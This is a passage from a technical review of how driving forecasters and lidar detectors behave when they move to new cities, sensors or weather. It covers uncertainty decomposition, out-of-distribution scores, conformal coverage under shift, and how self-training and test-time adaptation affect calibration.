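The dataset could be used to test the effects of weather and location separately. The standard split leaves out the 3,669 wet or snowy Moscow scenes, where the weather changes but the city doesn't. Scoring a forecaster on those scenes would show the effect of weather, and scoring it on the dry scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor would show the effect of location. Each scene is labelled with both, and Malinin and colleagues provide tools for dividing the data differently. More recent work such as *ControlledShifts* (2026)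 tests forecasters on targeted shifts from the start.

Bad weather also affects the "true" paths that the benchmark checks forecasts against, because they come from the same tracking system on the car, which has to work through rain and snow. If the system places vehicles less precisely in snow, a correct forecast gets a worse score there. The benchmark also scores only vehicles that the system followed for the full five seconds. It leaves out a car that disappears behind spray after three seconds, and a forecaster may be least reliable on such vehicles.

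## Can a forecaster tell when it is in unfamiliar conditions?

On the Shifts data, the baseline forecasters were almost as uncertain in Moscow as in cities that were new to them. Malinin and colleagues suspected that the cause was data uncertainty (also called aleatoric uncertainty), which more training data can't remove. A forecaster can also have model uncertainty (or epistemic uncertainty) because its training data held few similar scenes. More recordings of such scenes would reduce it.

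### How an open future hides a lack of data

Researchers can separate the two with an ensemble, using entropy as the measure of uncertainty. For a list of possible outcomes with probabilities $p_i$, entropy is $H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$. It is zero when one outcome has probability 1, and 0.69 when two outcomes have 0.5 each. For an ensemble of $M$ forecasters,

$$\underbrace{H\Bigl(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m\Bigr)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{data uncertainty}}+\text{model uncertainty},$$

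so model uncertainty is whatever remains of the total after subtracting the average uncertainty of the individual forecasters. It grows as they disagree. The table gives an invented example with two copies.

| Scene | Copy A | Copy B | Total | Data | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar T-junction | left 0.5, right 0.5 | left 0.5, right 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar T-junction | left 0.9, right 0.1 | left 0.1, right 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
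| Unfamiliar road | straight 0.95, turn 0.05 | straight 0.75, turn 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

Total uncertainty is the same at the familiar and unfamiliar junctions, and it is lower on the unfamiliar road than at the familiar junction. Only the disagreement between the two copies reveals the unfamiliar scenes, and it fails to do so if both copies learned the same wrong pattern from the same data.

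In *Stochasticity in Motion*, Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2024) applied this split to three published forecasters, LAformer, PGP and LaPred, on nuScenes. Because forecasts are spread over a plane rather than a short list of options, they fitted a mixture of normal distributions to each forecaster's end points and estimated the entropies from random points drawn from the mixtures. The table shows how strongly each kind of uncertainty correlated with forecast error (minADE over five paths) on the original data.

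| Ensemble | Total | Data | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of each design | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Three LAformers | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Three PGPs | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Three LaPreds | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

Total uncertainty was usually the best guide to error, and single forecasters reached correlations of only 0.15 to 0.27. But a correlation of 0.38 means uncertainty accounts for about 14% of the variation in error.

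Distelzweig and colleagues created shifted data by altering nuScenes scenes. They reversed or shuffled the target vehicle's past track, blanked half of every vehicle's history, or deleted three-quarters of the lanes. Errors rose, and in most cases the correlation between total uncertainty and error fell. Mixing the three designs gave a higher correlation than using a single forecaster in every comparison.

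Model uncertainty was the clearest sign that a scene had been altered. For every alteration except the blanked history, median uncertainty was above the upper quartile for the original scenes. An alarm set at that quartile would go off in one in four original scenes and in more than half of the scenes with any of those alterations. However, the alterations imitate a broken perception system, and a reversed track is much stranger than a street in another city.

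### A density model and a separate error predictor

Running three forecasters takes time, so Wiederer and colleagues attached two small components to a single one. They first trained the forecaster, whose encoder summarises each road user's track and surroundings within 50 m as 128 numbers, and then froze it. They fitted a mixture of six normal distributions to these summaries over the training data. A new case gets a high unfamiliarity score if it falls where the mixture has low density. Density-aware recalibration of detectors uses a similar idea.

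The other component is a small network that predicts the forecast's error from the same 128 numbers, much as the winning Shifts entry predicted its own error. Together, the components add 0.14 milliseconds, or about 5%, to the running time.

The table compares scores for the same forecaster on the Shifts evaluation data, with the retention area based on weighted ADE.

| Score | AUROC | Retention area |
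|---|---|---|
| Density of the summaries | 56.8% | 0.440 |
| Average confidence of the paths | 54.6% | 0.440 |
| Gaussian process variance | 52.6% | 0.265 |
| Predicted error | 52.3% | 0.232 |
| Forecaster's own stated spread | 50.3% | 0.244 |
| Random | 50% | 0.536 |
| Perfect ranking of errors | not applicable | 0.190 |

Density was the best score for detecting shift but one of the two worst for predicting error. Ranking by predicted error achieved 88% of the improvement over random that a perfect ranking would give, but predicted error barely separated the new cities from Moscow. Wiederer and colleagues conclude that one score can't both detect shift and predict error.

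An AUROC of 56.8% is still low. The encoder's summaries probably keep mostly what helps to forecast a path, so a straight lane in Ann Arbor may produce nearly the same 128 numbers as one in Moscow. The density model also benefited from labelled shifted scenes, because Wiederer and colleagues chose its number of normal distributions by its AUROC on development data that include them.

### Training uncertainty to follow error

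*Reliable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction via Error Aligned Uncertainty Optimization* adds a loss to the training of the forecaster itself. The loss works like the one Munir and colleagues used for detectors, but it sorts forecasts by whether their average error is below 1.6 m and whether the forecaster's certainty is above a threshold.

A forecaster can achieve a low value on this loss with forecasts that are inaccurate and uncertain, which are useless for driving. Training with the unweighted loss raised the weighted ADE of the flow-based Shifts baseline from 1.47 to 1.70 m. Giving accurate and certain forecasts three times the weight removed this problem. The table shows that baseline before and after training with the weighted loss.

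| Measure | In-domain | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted ADE, in metres | 1.465 → 1.388 | 1.523 → 1.514 |
| Correlation of uncertainty with error | 0.475 → 0.567 | 0.522 → 0.620 |
| Retention area | 0.418 → 0.328 | 0.358 → 0.290 |

Uncertainty followed error more closely on both in-domain and shifted data. Accuracy improved by 5% in-domain but by less than 1% on shifted data, so the accuracy gap widened from 0.058 to 0.126 m.

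The paper describes the result as better calibration, but neither the correlation nor the retention area measures calibration. Its AUROC figures are for separating accurate forecasts from inaccurate ones, so they don't show whether uncertainty was higher in the new cities.

### Forecasting the second half of the past

A forecaster's error would be a direct warning, but nobody can compute it until the future has happened. De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, get around this by setting a forecasting task whose answer is already known. They keep the trained encoder from Wiederer and colleagues frozen and proceed as follows:

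1. They split the five seconds of observed track into an early half of 12 positions and a later half of 13, and stretch each to the length the network requires.
2. They train a new decoder to predict the later half from the encoder's summary of the early half.
3. In use, the software compares this prediction with the track the car has already observed and computes the NLL.
4. It then computes the gradient of the NLL at the input to the decoder's last layer, which measures how strongly a small change there would alter the NLL. The length of this gradient is the unfamiliarity score. No weights change.

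On Shifts, the score had an AUROC of 71.0%. De Vita and colleagues compare this with the earlier 56.8%, although the density model had reached 59.3% on a forecaster with a fixed spread. The NLL without the gradient reached only 51.0%.

A simplified case suggests why the two can differ so much. For one coordinate with predicted position $\mu$, stated spread $\sigma$ and true position $y$, the loss and the size of its gradient with respect to $\mu$ are

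$$\ln\sigma+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{|y-\mu|}{\sigma^2}.$$

If a turning car has a spread of 2 m and the forecast misses by 2 m, the loss is 1.2 and the gradient is 0.5. If a parked car has a spread of 10 cm and the forecast misses by 10 cm, the loss is −1.8 and the gradient is 10. The loss is higher for the turning car only because turns are harder to predict, in Moscow or anywhere else, so the loss has the same weakness as total uncertainty. The gradient is largest when a very precise forecast is slightly off.

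The result depends heavily on where the gradient is taken and what the network reconstructs. Taking the gradient at the encoder's summary instead of the last layer lowered the AUROC to 60.2%. Networks that reconstructed the whole track, or filled in random gaps in it, reached at most 57.5% with any of the gradients.

De Vita and colleagues also trained forecasters on Argoverse without right turns, without left turns or without fast vehicles, then used the missing manoeuvres as the unfamiliar cases. The AUROCs were 71.3%, 70.3% and 79.2%. However, the unfamiliar cases often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones, the opposite of the pattern on Shifts. They suspect that training had not converged after they removed so much data, and they report that results varied more between runs. If unfamiliar cases typically score lower, an AUROC above 50% requires treating low scores as the sign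 of unfamiliarity, and an engineer without labelled unfamiliar data wouldn't know to do that.

The method did much better in a simple highway simulator, where it monitored a driving policy one second before a collision. At intersections its AUROC for separating collisions from safe drives was 96.1%, compared with 67.9% for the best alternative. At merges every method reached at least 99%, so those collisions were easy to recognise.

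### What an AUROC of 71% means in use

The number of false alarms depends on the alarm threshold, which an AUROC doesn't set. If the scores for familiar and unfamiliar scenes follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 71% means that the two averages are 0.78 standard deviations apart. The table gives, on that assumption, the share of unfamiliar scenes that an alarm would catch at several false-alarm rates.

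| Familiar scenes that trigger a false alarm | Unfamiliar scenes caught, AUROC 71% | Unfamiliar scenes caught, AUROC 56.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 8% |
| 10% | 31% | 15% |
| 20% | 48% | 27% |
| 69% | 90% | 77% |

If 100 of 1,000 scenes are unfamiliar and the false-alarm rate is 10%, the better detector catches 31 of the unfamiliar scenes and raises 90 false alarms, so about three in four of its alarms are false. To catch 90 of the unfamiliar scenes, it would have to raise about 620 false alarms. A car that slowed down at every alarm would then slow down in about 710 of the 1,000 scenes.

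The same score could be much more useful for a whole drive than for a single scene. If a car averages the scores of 25 independent scenes from the same city, the averages for familiar and unfamiliar cities are 3.9 standard deviations apart, and an alarm with a 1% false positive rate catches 94% of unfamiliar cities. Scenes from one street aren't independent, so the real gain would be smaller.

A forecaster can also wait and compare its old forecasts with what happened. *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) builds on a running total called CUSUM. In a simple version, the software subtracts 1.5 m from each error, adds the result to a total that can't fall below zero, and raises an alarm when the total reaches 5 m. Errors of 1 m keep the total at zero, while errors of 2.5 m trigger the alarm after five forecasts.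 But at a busy junction where errors of 3 m are normal, the alarm would go off after four forecasts.

Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, monitor a forecaster's errors because its forecasts can stay plausible, with no rise in stated uncertainty, while accuracy collapses. They found that errors often fall into separate low and high groups that change with the traffic, so their method identifies the current group and adapts its threshold. They provide guarantees on the detection delay and the false-alarm rate, and report shorter delays and fewer false alarms. The software can't check a five-second forecast until five seconds later, so the method is better suited to detecting a change of city than one odd manoeuvre.

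### Traffic rules between Boston and Singapore

Manas, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification*, try to give a forecaster knowledge that may be missing from its recordings. Their forecaster assigns probabilities to 415 fixed candidate paths. It estimates model uncertainty with a Gaussian process layer, as the second-placed Shifts entry did, and data uncertainty for each scene with a further layer.

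A language model turned written rules, such as staying on the road and stopping at red lights, into small programs, which people checked. The programs marked which candidate paths in each training scene obeyed the rules, and the forecaster first learned to predict these marks. It then trained on real paths, with a penalty for moving far from what it had learned about the rules.

The table compares it with a simpler Gaussian process classifier that has no rules, listing NLL first and then the average rank of the true path among the 415 candidates. Lower is better for both.

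| Trained in | Tested in | No rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Boston | 3.31 / 13.6 | 3.19 / 12.2 |
| Singapore | Boston | 3.65 / 21.6 | 3.54 / 17.6 |
| Singapore | Singapore | 3.31 / 13.6 | 3.23 / 12.5 |
| Boston | Singapore | 3.52 / 18.4 | 3.47 / 16.6 |

In Boston, a rule-trained forecaster from Singapore typically gave the true path a probability of 2.9%, compared with 4.1% for one trained in Boston. The rules lowered negative log-likelihood (NLL) in both cities but didn't reduce the loss from moving. Training in the other city raised NLL by 0.35 in Boston and 0.24 in Singapore with the rules, and by 0.34 and 0.21 without them. The rank of the true path worsened less with the rules. The published NLL and rank of the classifier without rules are identical in the two home-city tests, including their standard deviations, so one row may be a copying error.

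With the full nuScenes training set, the rule-trained forecaster had an expected calibration error of 0.02, compared with 0.05 for the original classifier it builds on. Manas and colleagues don't report calibration error for the moves between cities, and the NLL doesn't show how much of the loss came from miscalibrated confidence.

### Coverage promised and coverage reached

Conformal prediction turns a forecast into a region that contains the true position with at least a chosen probability, even if the forecaster's own uncertainty estimates are wrong. An engineer runs the forecaster on, say, 99 calibration cases, sorts the errors and takes the 90th smallest. If that error is 4 m, the software draws a circle with a 4 m radius around each new forecast, and the true position falls inside at least 90% of the time on average. This guarantee holds only if the new cases are exchangeable with the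 calibration cases, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference.

Conformal calibration works well under matching conditions. In *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026), calibrating on held-out data brought a highway forecaster's coverage close to its 95% target. The table gives results for less favourable conditions, all with a 90% target. The nuScenes results come from *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), and the others from *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026).

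| Calibrated on | Tested on | Coverage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Straight driving, nuScenes | Turns, nuScenes | 66.9% |
| The same, with a correction for shift | Turns, nuScenes | 90.5% |
| Slow traffic | Fast traffic | 99.8% |
| Half of an unfamiliar pedestrian scene | Other half of that scene | 90.9% on average |

When the regions were calibrated on straight driving, a third of turning cars fell outside them, although the target was one in ten. Regions calibrated on slow traffic were much larger than necessary for fast traffic, which mostly drives straight, so a planner that avoided them would brake unnecessarily. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes* concludes from this that coverage never falls short when speed changes, but calibrating on fast traffic and testing on slow traffic would probably make the regions too small.

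The pedestrian result is weaker than it looks because the calibration cases came from the test scene, although the forecaster had not trained on it. The result shows that labels from the test scene restore coverage. The paper's claim that the guarantee requires exchangeability but not identical distributions is also mistaken, because exchangeable cases always have the same distribution.

Long and colleagues' correction requires a limit, set in advance, on how far the new conditions can differ from the calibration data. It then enlarges the region by taking the threshold at a level above 90% or by adding a margin to it. If the limit is too small, the guarantee fails, and if it is too large, the regions become too big to be useful. *When Environments Shift* (2026) takes a similar approach for regions that must cover every road user at every time step, because ordinary conformal regions of this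 kind lose their coverage under shift.

### Unfamiliar scenes with good forecasts, and familiar ones with bad forecasts

An alarm for unfamiliar scenes protects a car only if the forecaster tends to be wrong in them. Between Boston and Singapore, Long and colleagues found that the 90th percentile of the forecast error differed by only 0.2 m, at about 24 m in both cities. An alarm that recognised Singapore perfectly would have marked forecasts that were about as good as those in Boston. (A region 24 m in radius is too large to plan around in either city.)

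A forecaster can also make bad forecasts in familiar scenes. Wiederer and colleagues show two in-domain scenes in which their forecaster missed a lane change and a right turn. The error predictor gave both scenes a high uncertainty, whereas a detector of unfamiliar scenes is supposed to not flag them.

A rough estimate from the reported figures suggests that a perfect shift detector would help little on Shifts. The forecaster's weighted ADE was 1.03 m in-domain, 1.23 m on shifted data and 1.07 m overall, so about a fifth of the cases were shifted. If the detector handed over every shifted case first and the rest in random order, the retention area would be about 0.52, against 0.54 for random order across all cases (lower is better). Ordering cases by predicted error gave 0.23, even though predicted error hardly separates the cities.

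The error predictor also worked nearly as well in the new cities, although it was trained only on data from Moscow. Its retention area was 43% of the random value in-domain and 44% on shifted data. It might fail under a harsher shift, such as the shuffled tracks and missing lanes that weakened the link between uncertainty and error for Distelzweig and colleagues. An unfamiliarity alarm could then warn that the predicted errors are unreliable. Wiederer and colleagues leave open how a planner should use the two scores.

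## Does adapting to unlabelled local data repair a model's confidence or spoil it?

A car that detects that it is in an unfamiliar city can slow down or request help. It also records the data that its models lacked in training, but this data is unlabelled. Many researchers have tried to continue training models on such data, and most of their methods use the model's own confidence to decide what it should learn.

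In self-training, a detector predicts boxes on recordings from the target, and the software keeps the confident boxes as pseudo-labels. The detector then trains on them as if annotators had drawn them, and the cycle repeats.

### How a wrong threshold feeds on itself

Suppose the software keeps every box with a confidence of at least 0.9. Where the detector was trained, 95% of those boxes are correct. In a new city 70% are, so 300 of the first 1,000 pseudo-labels are wrong. If many of the wrong ones are hedges about as high as a car, retraining on them trains the detector to label such hedges as cars. In the next round, another 200 hedges pass the threshold, along with 150 more real cars. Now 500 of 1,350 labels are wrong, or 37%, and the detector still gives every one of them a confidence of at least 0.9.

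Cars that score below the confidence threshold lead to the opposite error. The simplest version of self-training treats anything without a pseudo-label as background, so the detector learns to ignore these cars.

Self-training can still help. Wrong labels that have little in common are hard for a network to learn, and it can learn what local cars look like from the correct ones. A stricter confidence threshold also helps if wrong boxes tend to have lower confidence than correct ones. But finding the threshold at which 95% of boxes are correct takes labels from the new city, and self-training is supposed to work without them.

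Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026) make this dependence their main objection to such methods in *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, a review of detectors used outside their training conditions. They note that pseudo-label thresholds, uncertainty weights and training schedules that move from easy to hard examples all assume that confidence indicates correctness. Shift often breaks that assumption, and by different amounts for different classes and object sizes. It can do so even when a method has made the features of source and target images look alike.

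The review argues that adaptation should lower the target error only under constraints, including a limit on the target's calibration error. Almost none of the roughly 60 published methods in its table explicitly addresses calibration error, and for most of them the review lists bias amplification as the main failure. It makes no new measurements, so this is a reasoned judgement that doesn't show how often the failure occurs.

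### Self-training for lidar detectors

*ST3D* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2021) presents a self-training method designed around the weaknesses of lidar pseudo-labels. It first addresses box size, because a detector with a size bias produces pseudo-labels of the wrong size and then learns those sizes again. During training on the source data, the method therefore resizes each labelled car by random factors (random object scaling), much as Eskandar and colleagues later did.

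They also replace the class confidence used to choose pseudo-labels. An additional output predicts the IoU between each box and the true one, and this prediction matched the boxes' actual fit more closely than the class confidence did. A box with a predicted IoU of at least 0.6 becomes a label, and a box below 0.25 counts as background. Training ignores the regions of boxes between these values, so uncertain boxes count as neither objects nor background.

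Every two passes through the data, the software compares new boxes with stored ones. If two match, it keeps the one with the higher score. It ignores a stored box after two rounds in a row without a match and deletes it after three. Yang and colleagues also distort the training scenes more strongly as training goes on, because confident boxes are mostly easy cases.

The table gives 3D AP for cars with a version of SECOND, at an IoU threshold of 0.7. The second column gives results for Wang and colleagues' method, which resizes the training cars using the target's average car size.

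| Move | No adaptation | Training cars resized | ST3D | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo to KITTI | 27.5 | 59.2 | 61.8 | 73.5 |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 17.9 | 21.2 | 54.1 | 73.5 |
| Waymo to Lyft | 54.3 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 68.8 |
| Waymo to nuScenes | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.2 | 34.9 |

ST3D improved every score, but by only 3 points from Waymo to nuScenes, where the target lidar is much sparser. Much of its gain on KITTI came from random object scaling. From Waymo to KITTI, scaling alone raised AP from 27.5 to 54.7, self-training without scaling reached only 34.8, and the two together reached 61.8. Self-training reaches a much higher score when something else has already removed the largest error.

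Yang and colleagues tested the thresholds on the same move, starting from a detector trained on resized cars. AP was 73.4 when they ignored detections scoring between 0.25 and 0.6. With a single threshold, it was 70.1 at 0.6 and 68.0 at 0.25. Raising only the upper limit of the ignored band to 0.7 lowered AP to 66.2, apparently because too few cars then qualified as labels. An engineer without labelled KITTI scenes would not have noticed this 7-point drop.

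Later versions mainly try to reduce errors in the pseudo-labels. *ST3D++* (2021) keeps using labelled source data during self-training to counter the noise. With cars resized in the training data, it beat ordinary self-training by 8.7 points of AP for cars, 10.1 for pedestrians and 6.4 for cyclists. *STAL3D* (2024) also trains the network to produce similar features on source and target data, so that fewer bad labels build up over the rounds of self-training. In *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026), which moves lidar detectors between cars, drones and four-legged robots, one team used a segmentation network to refine the pseudo-labels before retraining.

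Yang and colleagues report AP and the quality of their pseudo-labels but no calibration error, so it is unclear whether their method improves or worsens the detector's calibration. It could worsen it by keeping the higher of two scores for the same car, which favours labels that the detector was overconfident about at least once.

### The same method in other hands

Zhang and colleagues repeated the move from Waymo to KITTI with PV-RCNN and found that the result depended heavily on when they stopped training. They also tried self-training on random parts of the KITTI training scenes. The table gives the 3D AP in easy cases after the worst and best epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data).

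| Unlabelled KITTI scenes used | Worst epoch | Best epoch |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50.9 | 67.3 |
| A quarter, first draw | 27.9 | 60.9 |
| A quarter, second draw | 46.6 | 66.2 |
| A tenth, first draw | 44.5 | 64.1 |
| A tenth, second draw | 52.4 | 77.4 |

The unadapted detector scored 25.1, and random object scaling alone raised this to 46.6. In the worst case, self-training undid nearly all of that gain. More unlabelled data didn't reliably help, since the highest score in the table came from a tenth of the scenes.

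Picking the best epoch requires labelled target data, so Zhang and colleagues object that a method that relies on this step no longer works without labels. A company with no labels can reasonably expect a result somewhere between the two columns. Zhang and colleagues also tested the adapted detector on Waymo again, where it did worse than before adaptation. They conclude that ST3D moves a detector's knowledge to the new place rather than broadening it.

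### Adapting while the car drives

Self-training, as in ST3D, makes many passes through stored recordings in a data centre. Test-time adaptation updates the model during use, on each small batch of scenes as it arrives. It suits changes that nobody can prepare for, such as a sudden snowstorm, but leaves engineers no time to inspect the result.

TENT, a method from 2021, updates the model on each batch to lower the entropy of its predictions, which is high when the probabilities are spread out. It uses no pseudo-labels. It changes only the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network and hold few parameters, so each update takes little compute.

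CoTTA, from 2022, uses two copies of the model. A teacher predicts labels for several altered versions of the input, and a student trains on them. The teacher's weights $\theta_T$ then move slightly towards the student's, $\theta_S$:

$$\theta_T \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_T+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_S.$$

With $\alpha=0.999$, for example, about 700 updates replace half of the original teacher. A few bad batches hardly change the teacher, but an error that the student repeats all day will. CoTTA therefore also resets some randomly chosen weights to their original values.

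### Why lower entropy raises confidence

For a detector that scores each class separately, with a raw score $z$ and a confidence $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$, the entropy and its slope are

$$H=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p),\qquad \frac{\partial H}{\partial z}=-z\,p\,(1-p).$$

Training moves $z$ against the slope. This raises every positive score and lowers every negative one, so confidences above 0.5 go up and those below 0.5 go down. The formula doesn't include the true label, so this happens whether a prediction is right or wrong. The push is strongest at a confidence of about 0.82, where predictions are already fairly confident.

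Suppose a detector returns 100 boxes at confidence 0.7 and 70 are correct. It is perfectly calibrated, and the entropy of each box is 0.61. If an update raises all the confidences to 0.95 and changes nothing else, entropy falls to 0.20 and D-ECE rises from zero to 0.25. If the update also corrected 25 of the wrong boxes, D-ECE would stay at zero but entropy would fall by the same amount, so a system that monitors only entropy can't distinguish the two outcomes.

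Multiplying all the raw scores by the same number above 1 lowers entropy. With two classes, doubling the scores raises a confidence of 0.7 to 0.84 and changes no decision. This is temperature scaling in reverse, with a temperature of 0.5, and the scale factors that TENT adjusts can have a similar effect. Accuracy can rise too, because the same update may refit the rescaling layers to the new data, but the objective does not make confidence rise in step with accuracy.

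The confidences that fall matter as well. A faint pedestrian at 0.3 might drop to 0.1 and disappear below the cut-off.

### Test-time adaptation on lidar data

Li, Hu and Duan (2026), in *FIND*, compared six methods with a version of SECOND. (These are Dongxiao Li and his co-authors, a different team from the Li and colleagues who built UniDrive.) Besides TENT and CoTTA, the comparison includes four newer methods:

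- Reg-TTA3D uses confidence to refine the boxes.
- MOS merges suitable earlier versions of the detector into one.
- DUO lowers the uncertainty about both the class and the geometry of each object.
- FIND is Li, Hu and Duan's own method.

The table gives 3D AP for moderately difficult cars. In the third column, the KITTI scenes also contain severe artificial corruptions, such as fog, snow and missing beams, and the score is an average over eight kinds of corruption. The last column gives the processing time per lidar scan on a powerful graphics card.

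| Method | nuScenes to KITTI | Waymo to KITTI | Waymo to corrupted KITTI | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 13.8 | 26.7 | 14.4 | not reported |
| TENT | 19.3 | 34.6 | 20.5 | 88 ms |
| CoTTA | 47.6 | 35.3 | 26.4 | 179 ms |
| Reg-TTA3D | 49.3 | 61.0 | 31.9 | 206 ms |
| MOS | 51.1 | 64.2 | 32.6 | 3,088 ms |
| DUO | 50.1 | 62.4 | 31.1 | 158 ms |
| FIND | 54.7 | 67.1 | 34.0 | 194 ms |
| Trained on KITTI | 73.5 | 73.5 | not reported | not reported |

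The newer methods did about as well on KITTI as ST3D did after 30 passes through the target data. TENT, which only lowers entropy, improved least. A lidar that completes ten scans per second leaves 100 ms to process each one. On this hardware, only TENT would keep up without skipping scans, while MOS would take half a minute to process one second of driving.

Adaptation lowered the score in some cases, which the averages hide. Under severe motion blur, the Waymo-trained detector scored 10.2 without adaptation and 7.4 with TENT. On scans altered to imitate a different lidar, it scored 14.2 without adaptation and about 13.3 with either TENT or CoTTA. When the detector was trained on KITTI itself and only the corruptions were new, TENT raised the average from 55.0 to 55.2 and FIND raised it to 59.6. So there was less to gain from adaptation in bad weather alone than after a change of dataset.

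FIND tries to separate the shape of a car from patterns specific to the lidar that scanned it. It links the points inside each predicted box to their neighbours and splits the resulting shape into 12 frequency bands, from the broad outline to fine detail. Bands whose strength varies a lot from object to object tend to differ most between datasets, so the method filters them more heavily. One copy of the detector receives only the points that the filter keeps and produces the pseudo-labels. A second copy receives the scene with the sensor-specific part randomly exaggerated or reduced, and is trained to predict the same labels.

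FIND thus selects points by geometry instead of confidence, but the labels are still the detector's own predictions. The filter works only inside predicted boxes, so it can do little about a car that the detector missed.

Li and colleagues report AP alone. A method could therefore gain 40 points and still give its remaining false cars a confidence of 0.99.

### Calibration before and after adaptation

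Most of the studies above do not settle how adaptation affects calibration. One segmentation study on driving data, *DA-Cal*, reports that DAFormer's self-training lowered the calibration error in all three shifts.

The other results come from ordinary image classification. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, ran TENT on small photographs with added noise. The noise stayed the same, but the network became more and more overconfident as TENT continued, which steadily raised its calibration error to three times its starting value.

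In *Contrastive Test-Time Adaptation* (2022), an entropy-based method called SHOT had an expected calibration error of 2.97% after adaptation, compared with 0.65% for a method that learns by comparing images with one another. Both averages are low, but in the worst confidence bin, SHOT's confidence differed from its accuracy by 39 points, compared with 8 for the other method.

*Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024) reports the opposite result. Its method, EATA-C, treats uncertainty due to the model separately from uncertainty due to the image. On corrupted photographs, it raised accuracy from 39.8% to 65.9% and lowered ECE from 7.5% to 3.3%.

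These findings are compatible. For an overconfident model, the gap between confidence and accuracy after adaptation is the old gap plus the rise in confidence minus the rise in accuracy. If average confidence goes from 90% to 95% while accuracy goes from 69% to 82%, the gap shrinks from 21 points to 13. The EATA-C figures fit this pattern. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so it was at most 47.3% before adaptation and at least 62.6% afterwards. It rose by at least 15 points, but calibration still improved because accuracy rose by 26.

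Adaptation is most likely to repair calibration early on, when the model makes many errors that it can correct. Once accuracy stops rising, further increases in confidence add to the calibration error. A lidar detector moved from Waymo to KITTI has much more accuracy to gain than one that has lost only a little in light rain, but entropy minimisation raises the second detector's confidence anyway.

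### Why the old temperature no longer fits

Adaptation changes the model, so a temperature fitted beforehand may no longer suit it. Nam and colleagues compared several ways of correcting the confidence of classifiers that adapt. On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, averaged over 12 combinations of network and adaptation method, a temperature fitted on source data left an ECE of 21.9%, while Monte Carlo dropout left 13.8%. On a stream of CIFAR-100 photographs in which the kind of corruption kept changing, the temperature left 44.4% and dropout 12.4%. Their main comparison doesn't list the uncorrected error, so the temperature may have been no better than no correction.

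Their own method, SICL, replaces confidence with a test of consistency. It changes the style of an image inside the network, such as its contrast and colouring, in 20 random ways and records the share $s$ of versions that still get the same class. A model may also give the same class whatever the image shows, so the method distorts the content too and records the share $c$ that still get that class. The new confidence is

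$$\hat{p}=(1-c)\,s.$$

If 18 of 20 restyled images keep their class and 4 of 20 distorted ones do, the confidence is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. A classifier that has come to label every image a car would keep the same class for all the restyled and distorted images, so its confidence would be zero. SICL lowered the two errors above to 7.7% and 5.5%. The repeated runs need no labels or further training, and five versions were enough to bring the average error below 10%.

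Nam and colleagues didn't test their method on object detectors. A version for driving would have to decide which boxes in the 20 outputs belong to the same object, and that step spoiled the detector ensembles of Beemelmanns and colleagues.

### Long runs and the way back

A model that adapts all day can drift a long way. The threefold rise in calibration error under TENT happened within a single type of noise, but a car meets many conditions one after another. Accuracy after adaptation can also depend strongly on the method. In Nam and colleagues' tests on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the same 101-layer network ended at 55.8% accuracy with SAR and 19.4% with EATA, the predecessor of EATA-C.

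A detector that has adapted to fog faces another shift when the weather clears. The loss that Zhang and colleagues saw on Waymo suggests that it may then do worse in clear weather than it did before adapting. CoTTA's resets are meant to limit this forgetting, and EATA-C penalises changes to the network for the same reason. Engineers could also keep the original weights and switch back to them, but the car would need a reliable way to detect when conditions have changed.

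Deshmukh and colleagues say that tests of detectors rarely cover a sequence of places or seasons, and that test-time adaptation for detection is barely explored. The second claim is too strong for lidar, since Reg-TTA3D and MOS both predate their review. But the comparison in FIND covers each shift separately, so it doesn't show whether a detector that had adapted to snow would still work on a dry road.

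### Learning without trusting the confidence

Some methods don't take their training signal from the model's confidence. Random object scaling, for example, corrects the size bias before any pseudo-label exists. Deshmukh and colleagues suggest using large pretrained vision models as an outside check on pseudo-labels. Such a model didn't learn from the same streets as the detector, so it may not mistake the same hedges for cars. They warn that it can also mislead when the target data is far from its own training data, and there is no settled way yet to combine the two models.

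A detector gets no later confirmation that a box was really a car. Forecasting models have a better source of labels, because software can compare old forecasts with what happened, as Guo and Su's monitor does. *Learning with Calibration* (2025) uses this advantage for forecasts of quantities that vary over space and time, where a model can train on observed outcomes instead of its own guesses. It doesn't deal with the paths of individual road users.

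Suppose a forecaster gives left turns at a certain type of junction a probability of 0.05. Over a week, a fleet's cars record 400 vehicles at such junctions in a new city, and 80 turn left. The software could then raise the probability towards 0.20 without any pseudo-labels. But the outcomes come from the cars' own tracking, so the count leaves out vehicles that the sensors lose from view, as in Shifts.

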